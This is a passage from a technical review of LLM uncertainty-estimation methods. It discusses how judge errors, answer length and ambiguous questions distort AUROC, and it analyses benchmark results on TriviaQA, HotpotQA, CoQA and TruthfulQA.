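| 7 | wrong | 12 | wrong | 0.70 |
| 8 | wrong | 12 | wrong | 0.80 |

The number of words can also serve as an uncertainty score. With the true labels, it ranks 4 of the 16 pairs correctly, ranks 4 incorrectly and ties on 8, so its AUROC is 0.50. The other score ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94.

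ROUGE-L marks answers 3 and 4 wrong, which leaves two apparent right answers and six apparent wrong ones. The number of words now gives the apparent wrong answer more uncertainty in 8 of the 12 pairs and ties in the other 4, so its AUROC rises to 0.83. The other score does so in only 9 pairs, because it correctly gave answers 3 and 4 less uncertainty than answer 2. Its AUROC falls to 0.75, below that of the useless word count.

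Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They tested eight uncertainty methods with four models of about 7 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, and marked the same answers in seven ways. Counting an answer's words or characters was competitive with real uncertainty methods when they marked by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when they used LLM judges. The ranks of answer probability, length-normalized probability and trained probes also changed considerably with the marking method.

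LLM judges were the least affected by answer length, and Santilli and colleagues recommend using them after checking them against human marks. Requiring an answer to contain every word of the reference doesn't penalize long answers either, but it agreed less well with human marks.

The models in this study had to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence", which gives length more influence than a prompt that asks for a bare name. The bias was probably smaller in Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA test, where the prompt encouraged very short answers. CoQA is more prone to the bias because its answers range from one word to a clause, but Santilli and colleagues didn't test it.

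Factors other than length can also affect both the uncertainty score and the correctness mark. Unusual words can make an answer less probable and reduce its overlap with the reference. If the same language model produces the uncertainty score and judges the answers, it may make the same mistakes in both. A probe trained on ROUGE-L marks could learn which answers ROUGE-L rejects, which would raise its score on a test marked the same way.

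### Why poor judges hurt the best methods most

A false fail, where a right answer is marked wrong, penalizes an uncertainty method that gave the answer high confidence and rewards one that gave it low confidence. A false pass, where a wrong answer is marked right, does the reverse. Good methods usually give right answers high confidence and wrong answers low confidence, so both errors tend to lower their scores.

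Take four right and four wrong answers. A perfect method ranks all the right ones above the wrong ones. A useless method ranks them, from most to least confident, as right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right. The judge makes a single error:

| Judge's error | AUROC, perfect method | AUROC, useless method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fails the most confident right answer | 0.80 | 0.27 |
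| Fails the least confident right answer | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Passes the most confident wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Passes the least confident wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The judge's errors can't improve the perfect method's measured performance, but they can raise or lower the useless method's. If the errors are random, the useless method still averages 0.50, so it will appear to improve consistently only if the errors are related to the method's scores.

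Ilia and Aziz measured this with four Llama and Qwen models. For each model, a person marked answers to 100 TriviaQA questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. They ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC using the human marks, then repeated the ranking with automatic judges of varying quality. A judge's F1 combines the share of its passes that are really right with the share of right answers that it passes. Averaged over the combinations of model and question set, their results were:

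| Judge's F1 | Change in AUROC, best method | Change in AUROC, worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| Below 0.3 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

The most striking case was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the graded one. When humans marked the answers, it ranked first out of 7 with an AUROC of 0.82, and entropy without grouping ranked last with 0.67. With poor judges, semantic confidence fell to an average rank of 6.3, while entropy without grouping rose to an average rank of 1.3 and an AUROC of 0.96.

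This rise probably occurs because this entropy and the poor judges both depend on wording. Ilia and Aziz computed the entropy by counting identical answers, so it is low when a model repeats the same few words and high when it rephrases a sentence. Exact match, one of the poor judges, also marks bare names right and sentences wrong.

However, the best method's AUROC rose in 4 of the 12 combinations even with poor judges. In three of these, the best method was the answer's probability, with or without length normalization. Part of the average change also comes from how Ilia and Aziz chose the methods. With only 100 questions, luck has usually helped the method that ranks first and hurt the one that ranks last, so even unbiased marking errors would tend to bring their scores closer together.

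A judge's agreement with people only roughly predicted whether it would rank the methods correctly. Among judges with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. On TriviaQA answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, marking by ROUGE-L above 0.1 was about as accurate as the two LLM judges, but its errors were more harmful to verbalized confidence. Errors by GPT-5.4 mini seemed more harmful to the answer's probability. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to mark some of their own answers by hand and check whether the judge also ranks the uncertainty methods correctly. In their tests, about 100 answers were enough to tell good judges from poor ones.

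### Questions with several right answers

Questions with several valid answers can produce high uncertainty scores even if the judge makes no mistakes. A model asked to name a desert animal might give five different answers in five samples. All five can be right, but their entropy is the highest possible for five samples. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers, each has a probability of 1/N, so an uncertainty score equal to the negative log of the answer's probability is ln N.

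To separate this effect from missing knowledge, *Why Don't You Know?* compares three versions of 539 questions. GPT-5 wrote the versions, and people checked and often corrected them:

- A single-answer version has one right answer, so errors come from missing knowledge.
- A multiple-answer version accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- An ambiguous version lacks a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?" The judge accepts a request for clarification or a refusal, but no specific answer.

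The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores. They mixed the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones, because nearly all the answers to ambiguous questions counted as wrong. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Score | Single-answer | Multiple-answer | Single-answer and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's probability | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.780 |
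| Semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| Number of meanings | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.747 |
| Degree score | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Semantic density | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.834 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.691 | 0.607 | 0.651 |

(Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability lies close in meaning to the graded answer.)

Ambiguity lowered the AUROC of all 16 scores, by 0.01 to 0.04. Having several valid answers lowered it for 13 scores and raised it for the other three: entropy without grouping, semantic entropy and the number of meanings. The standard error is about 0.02, so these three increases could be noise, but the drop of 0.11 for semantic density is too large to be noise.

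Larger models were more sensitive to questions with several answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, all 16 scores lost at least 0.17. Verbalized confidence fell from 0.819 to 0.519 with that model and from 0.921 to 0.625 with GPT-4.1. One possible explanation in the paper is that a small model knows only one valid answer and repeats it, while a large model knows several and alternates between them. Newer reasoning models had the same weakness. With GPT-5.6, the degree score's PRR fell from 0.62 to 0.18.

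Ambiguity usually had the opposite effect on the scores. The models chose one interpretation and answered as if it were the only one, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification or declined on 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and the other four models on less than 1%. However, the instruction to "provide only the answer" discouraged clarifying questions. A different prompt might have produced more of them, and probably different AUROCs.

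### When uncertainty comes from the question

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty methods work well on unambiguous questions but perform close to chance on ambiguous ones. Its theoretical explanation, as summarized in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), is that disagreement between a model's sampled answers is guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if the question itself leaves no uncertainty about the answer.

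Sampling did better in another 2025 study. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe it, Yongjin Yang, Haneul Yoo and Hwaran Lee found with their MAQA dataset that entropy and agreement between answers remained reliable when questions had several answers, while verbalized confidence got much worse. *Why Don't You Know?*, which is based on MAQA questions, may have reached a different result because it asks for only one answer. The original questions generally ask for all the valid answers, so a model that knows the full list can repeat it every time. When asked for only one, the same model can give a different valid answer each time.

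One question in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' test was how many levels Pac-Man has. Valid answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). An error predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong, because the model's sampled answers differed. A version that also used an estimate of the question's ambiguity put the chance near zero.

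Across all of TriviaQA, adding this estimate raised the PRR of semantic entropy with Qwen3-14B from 0.64 to 0.76. Replacing the estimate with the ambiguity labels it was trained to predict gave only 0.67, so much of the gain probably came from other information about the model's answers that the estimate also used. The estimator was only moderately good at recognizing ambiguous TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.62.

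### Which datasets are most exposed

Some TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, even though each has a single reference answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a Qwen model to label the questions and reported that about 16% were ambiguous. Their accuracy figures imply a much higher share. Qwen3-14B got 75.9% of the unambiguous questions right, 67.5% of the ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall, which is possible only if nearly half were ambiguous. The true share is therefore uncertain, but all five models were less accurate on the questions labeled ambiguous.

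*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) also found many underspecified questions in both TriviaQA and HotpotQA, using a trained classifier. Every model it tested did significantly worse on them. The models answered without supporting text, and some HotpotQA questions may become clear once a model has the right paragraphs. Ambiguity is therefore a bigger problem in closed-book tests, although Vendrow and colleagues' audit found faulty or open-ended HotpotQA questions even with the text supplied. If a question has two reasonable readings but the answer key covers only one, a correct answer to the other reading is marked wrong.

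CoQA is the benchmark most vulnerable to differences in wording and to judges that lack context. Its questions can also be ambiguous, when "he" or "it" could refer to more than one person or thing. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) notes that a related dataset, Abg-CoQA, labels ambiguous conversational questions and adds turns that clarify them. Running uncertainty methods on those questions before and after the clarification would show how much of the disagreement comes from the question's ambiguity.

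These problems affect ARC-Challenge least. Its answer options usually make clear what a question means, only one option counts as right, and the length of the model's explanation doesn't affect whether its chosen letter matches the correct one.

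## What 24 methods scored on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA

Most studies of these datasets differ in their models, prompts and marking rules, so their results are hard to compare. In June 2026, Wang and Zhang removed many of those differences by running 22 uncertainty methods on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA with the same four models. Two other methods need a list of answer options, so they were tested only in the multiple-choice part of the benchmark, which uses TruthfulQA rather than ARC-Challenge. All 24 methods use only the text a model produces, so they also work on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

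### Accuracy and semantic entropy under one protocol

The models reasoned step by step before answering, and GPT-5.1 judged the free-text answers. Semantic entropy was the count-based version, with five samples.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, CoQA | AUROC of semantic entropy, TriviaQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.5% | 26.5% | 82.2% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
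| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | 35.1% | 88.2% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 56.1% | 92.4% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.8% | 62.4% | 95.6% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Average | 74.6% | 45.0% | 89.6% | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The accuracies come from runs in which each model answered once and stated its confidence. The semantic entropy scores measure how well it predicted errors in a separate set of low-temperature answers, which were about as accurate. Some answers must be missing from a few runs, because an accuracy such as 48.45% is impossible with exactly 500 answers.

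The benchmark's prompts for stated confidence came from *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, in which Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) left out HotpotQA's supporting facts because they made the questions too easy for recent models. This is further evidence that the models in the benchmark answered HotpotQA without its paragraphs. The benchmark therefore almost certainly compares HotpotQA questions answered from memory with CoQA questions about a text.

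### Why AUROC is lowest on CoQA

Averaged over the four models, 21 of the 22 methods had their lowest AUROC on CoQA. The exception was DiNCo, which was lowest on TriviaQA. The 21 results are not independent, because the methods used the same questions and many used the same samples. For semantic entropy, the average gap between CoQA and HotpotQA is about two standard errors, and the gap between CoQA and TriviaQA is only a little more than one. With DeepSeek-V3.2, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on CoQA than on TriviaQA.

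Plain stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.76 on HotpotQA and 0.67 on CoQA, twice the gap for semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang suggest that CoQA's long conversations add uncertainty that a method can't capture by comparing only questions and answers. That may be true of semantic entropy, but it doesn't explain the results for stated confidence, because a model that states its confidence has just read the conversation and the method doesn't compare answers.

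Marking errors could lower the AUROC of both kinds of method. GPT-5-mini was marked wrong on only about 22 CoQA questions, which gives its semantic entropy result a standard error of roughly 0.06. Having few errors doesn't itself lower an AUROC, but it increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge, GPT-5.1, marked 1% of the right answers wrong, about 5 of those 22 answers would actually be right. Random mistakes of this kind would lower a true AUROC of 0.75 to 0.69, the value Wang and Zhang measured. The same 1% would hardly affect the HotpotQA result, because GPT-5-mini made nearly 200 errors there.

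Such mistakes are also more likely on CoQA. Wang and Zhang say the judge received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. They don't mention giving it the passage or the earlier turns, which a judge may need as much as an entailment model does. They also don't mention checking the judge's marks against human marks.

The spread of question difficulty is another possible cause, and it would affect every method. Most CoQA questions are easy for these models, while closed-book HotpotQA mixes easy and hard types, and such a mix can raise AUROC by itself. Researchers can't tell from average results how much this matters, but they could check using the data Wang and Zhang have released.

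Unanimous samples may explain part of the gap for methods that compare answers. Suppose the five samples disagree on half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, and all the questions with disagreement get the same score. Then

AUROC = ½ × (1 + 0.5 − 0.1) = 0.70

If this were the main problem, methods that add other evidence should gain most on CoQA. DiNCo, which also considers the model's confidence in competing answers, did, beating semantic entropy by 0.08 on CoQA, 0.05 on HotpotQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA. But SteerConf, which compares the confidence a model states under different prompts, gained least on CoQA.

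Stated confidence can also produce many ties. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a sentiment dataset, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Such ties could do more harm on an easy dataset, where lower confidence is rarely warranted.

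### Why semantic entropy weakens with stronger models on TriviaQA

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.81 with Qwen3-4B and 0.71 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini made fewer than 60 errors, but the difference is still more than twice its standard error.

Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which would make its samples look inconsistent. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on TriviaQA and had nearly as low an AUROC there (0.73), yet semantic entropy worked better with it than with any other model on HotpotQA and CoQA. Varied wording should have made semantic entropy work worse on those datasets too.

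Repeated errors fit the TriviaQA results better than varied wording does. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer errors on which their samples disagree, so a larger share of their errors is unanimous. Plain stated confidence, which doesn't depend on disagreement between samples, had about the same AUROC with DeepSeek-V3.2 as with Qwen3-4B (0.74) and was higher with GPT-5-mini (0.79). Varied wording may still have contributed to GPT-5-mini's results, since semantic entropy scored lower with it than with DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three datasets. Counting the wrong answers with five matching samples would show how much each cause matters.

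### Why calibration is worst on HotpotQA

Plain stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA, 0.21 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on CoQA. Wang and Zhang attribute the HotpotQA result to overconfidence on difficult questions. Their figures allow a check of how much the models lowered their confidence there. Because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, the average confidence can't have been higher than accuracy plus ECE:

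| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B, CoQA | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-mini, TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini, HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini, CoQA | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

For Qwen3-4B, the last column is probably close to the actual average confidence, because a model this overconfident is likely to be overconfident in nearly every bin. If so, its confidence was only about 6 percentage points lower on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, although its accuracy was 22 points lower. GPT-5-mini's confidence fell much more. Overconfidence is therefore the right explanation for Qwen3-4B, but the difference between its results on the two datasets comes mostly from accuracy.

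### Spreading confidence over several answers

The most effective remedy on HotpotQA was to have the model divide its confidence among several possible answers. Wang, Ma and Liu introduced this method, which they call a verbalized probability distribution. In a version of the prompt in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), the model must list fewer than five candidates, including "None of the above", with confidences that add up to 1. A model unsure which team a basketball player joined might give the Kings 0.45, another team 0.20 and "None of the above" 0.35. Its answer would be the Kings, with a confidence of 0.45.

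With this method, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.64 to 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 0.58 to 0.37 for Qwen3-30B. Even the smaller model's improved confidence was not yet useful as a probability, because its Brier score of 0.23 was worse than the 0.19 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 25%, its accuracy in that run. Combining the method with five samples lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE to 0.08 and its Brier score to 0.14, which is better than the constant's.

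Wang, Ma and Liu tested which parts of the prompt matter, using HotpotQA and a set of medical cases. These are Qwen3-4B's average results on the two datasets:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with a stated confidence | 0.645 | 0.630 |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.640 | 0.570 |
| Full distribution | 0.681 | 0.331 |
| Distribution without "None of the above" | 0.597 | 0.501 |
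| Distribution that need not add up to 1 | 0.693 | 0.435 |

When a model can't name the right answer, a "None of the above" option lets it assign confidence to answers that aren't listed. Without that option, this confidence has to go to the listed answers.

The method works less well when a problem doesn't suggest several plausible answers. On a set of olympiad problems, mostly mathematics, asking for a distribution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65. Wang, Ma and Liu explain that a calculation usually leads to one result, which leaves the model few alternatives to compare.

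### When sampling made calibration worse

Repeating the question five times and combining the stated confidences improved calibration in most of Wang and Zhang's tests. On CoQA, however, it raised GPT-5-mini's ECE for all four ways of stating confidence, including from 0.01 to 0.11 for plain stated confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2's calibration there also got worse for three of the four.

Wang and Zhang's explanation is that a few inconsistent samples lower the combined confidence too much when a model is nearly always right. This implies that the method adds up the confidence of the samples that give an answer and divides by all five. If four samples give the right answer with a confidence of 0.97 and one gives something else, the result is

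(4 × 0.97) / 5 = 0.78

A confidence of 0.78 is usually too low for a model that gets about 95% of such questions right. After sampling, GPT-5-mini got 5.4% of the CoQA questions wrong, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.054 to its ECE of 0.108, and at least half of the calibration error must have come from underconfidence.

GPT-5-mini's original confidence matched its overall accuracy well, with an ECE of 0.01, but carried little information about which answers were wrong. Its Brier score was 0.041, barely better than the 0.042 it would have scored by stating 95.6% for every answer. Sampling raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73, but with so few errors, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

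In Wang and Zhang's results on CoQA, the two-guess method had an average ECE of 0.058 over the four models without sampling and 0.095 with it. This contradicts their statement that the sampled version was the best calibrated method on CoQA.

### Which method led on each dataset

A different method had the highest average AUROC on each dataset:

| Dataset | First | Second | Semantic entropy | Approximate standard error of the first |
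|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sampled distribution, 0.840 | SteerConf, 0.831 | 0.768 | 0.014 |
| HotpotQA | SteerConf, 0.858 | Sampled two guesses, 0.845 | 0.782 | 0.010 |
| CoQA | DiNCo, 0.817 | Sampled distribution, 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.020 |

SteerConf asks the same question with prompts that push the model towards more or less caution, on the assumption that well-founded confidence should change little. If the stated confidences have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

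confidence = μ × 1 / (1 + σ/μ) × share of prompts that produced the most common answer

Five confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If four of the five answers agree, SteerConf multiplies the mean by 0.86 for the spread of the confidences and by 0.8 for the agreement among the answers, which gives 0.55.

DiNCo corrects for a model that is too confident in several answers that can't all be true. If the total confidence in the chosen answer and its alternatives exceeds 1, DiNCo divides the confidence in the chosen answer by that total. For example, if a model gives Wilkie Collins 0.8, Charles Dickens 0.7 and Arthur Conan Doyle 0.5 as the creator of a character, the confidence in Collins falls to 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.40. An entailment model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the chosen answer. DiNCo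 then averages the corrected confidence with the agreement between samples. If that agreement is 0.6, the final confidence in Collins is 0.50.

The leads over second place, which range from 0.009 to 0.022, are too small to settle which method is best. None reaches twice its standard error unless the two methods' results are closely correlated. The standard errors in the table are probably too low as well, because they treat the four models' results as independent even though all four answered the same questions. Choosing the highest of 26 results per dataset (22 methods, four of them in two versions) also favors methods that scored well by chance.

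The leads of 0.07 to 0.08 over semantic entropy are much more convincing. Semantic entropy was weak even among the 11 sampling methods, with an overall average of 0.761. SelfCheckGPT, which measures how strongly the samples contradict the graded answer, averaged 0.783, and the degree score averaged 0.782. Wang and Zhang conclude that comparing answers with an entailment model works better than comparing them by embedding similarity, but semantic entropy uses an entailment model and scored below both of the embedding methods they single out. With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values, so it produces more ties than the degree score, which uses the entailment model's probabilities.

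A single answer with a stated distribution averaged 0.771, slightly better than semantic entropy, which needs five samples in addition to the graded answer. The single-answer method is therefore a good choice when extra model calls are expensive.

Stating confidence in words such as "I am not very sure" worked worst among the single-answer methods, with an average AUROC of 0.698. This result may not hold on other tests, since verbal hedging did best in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, a comparison of 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Wang and Zhang converted each phrase to a fixed number, but they note that a second model could instead interpret the phrase in context, which might preserve more of its meaning.

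A good AUROC did not guarantee usable probabilities. SteerConf ranked GPT-5-mini's CoQA answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its confidence scores were much too low, with an ECE of 0.44 when 96% of the answers were right. Wang and Zhang think the model reacted too strongly to the prompt that asked for the least confidence.

### The multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, the averages over the four models show a clear advantage for methods that compare the options:

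| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 75.7% | 0.692 | 0.166 |
| Stated confidence, one answer | 76.6% | 0.758 | 0.173 |
| Stated distribution, one answer | 76.6% | 0.795 | 0.089 |
| Stated distribution, sampled | 77.5% | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Two guesses, sampled | 76.1% | 0.848 | 0.106 |
| UF Calibration | 76.6% | 0.856 | 0.120 |
| T3 | 73.5% | 0.858 | 0.134 |

T3 has the model write an argument for every option, then shows it all the arguments and asks for its most likely answers and their probabilities. UF Calibration replaces the chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model still picks it. The method then combines the result with the entropy of the sampled answers.

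Both methods beat semantic entropy by about 0.16, far more than chance would explain. Their lead over the sampled two-guess method is about 0.01, which could be due to chance. T3 can also lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 78% accurate with ordinary answers and 66% with T3, possibly because arguments for wrong options led it to choose them.

Semantic entropy probably does badly on TruthfulQA because a model that has learned a popular misconception repeats it in every sample. TruthfulQA differs from the free-text datasets in its questions as well as its multiple-choice format, so semantic entropy's lower AUROC there doesn't show that the format is the cause. The results are also weak evidence about ARC-Challenge, whose questions test school science.

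### Did the correct option always come first?

Shen found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so a program that always chose the first option would get every question right. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which reduced that program's accuracy to 24.8%.

The fixed order of the options does no harm under TruthfulQA's usual scoring rule, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes as scoring each option separately, outside any list. The order causes problems when researchers put the options in a lettered list and forget to shuffle them.

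Wang and Zhang showed their models the options but don't say which version of the data they used or whether they shuffled the options. Their accuracies, from 69% for Qwen3-4B to 81% for GPT-5-mini, don't suggest that the models simply exploited the order. Shen shuffled the options and got similar accuracies, 69% for Qwen2.5-7B and 79% for Qwen2.5-14B. The order could still have had a smaller effect, which could distort AUROC as well as accuracy. If the right option always comes first, every other choice is an error, so a method that merely gives the first option more confidence would appear to detect mistakes. The released data should make this easy to check.

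Shuffling the options once removes the systematic advantage but leaves some noise. On questions with 20 options, *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that reordering the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Even when the three leading candidates kept their letters and positions, reordering the other options changed 15.3% and 6.0% of answers, respectively.

### Datasets built to test uncertainty

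Wang and Zhang call for benchmarks designed from the start to test uncertainty. They argue that a poor result on an ordinary question-answering dataset may reflect a weak method or a dataset that doesn't suit the test. CoQA's low AUROCs, for example, could come from the methods, the marking or the small number of errors.

Wang and Zhang name *UBench*, by a different Wang and Zhang (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), as an early example. It tests uncertainty through multiple-choice questions, so it leaves out much of what makes free text difficult. They particularly want tests in which a model answers a question and estimates its confidence together.

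*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) introduced RMCB, a benchmark of 347,496 chains of reasoning from six models on high-stakes subjects, each labelled for correctness. Because RMCB supplies answers as well as questions, researchers can test different methods on exactly the same answers. Wang and Zhang could do this for their sampling methods but not for methods that changed the prompt. The first tests on RMCB compared more than ten methods that learn from representations of the reasoning. The methods that best separated right from wrong answers were not the best calibrated, and more complex designs did not reliably do better.

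Researchers can't tell from shared labels why a model was uncertain. They need questions with a known source of uncertainty, such as the single-answer, multiple-answer and ambiguous versions in *Why Don't You Know?*. Wang and Zhang also list conflicting documents and randomness in generation as causes of uncertainty that future methods should tell apart. They want tests of longer conversations and of agents that use tools, where an early mistake can affect every later step.
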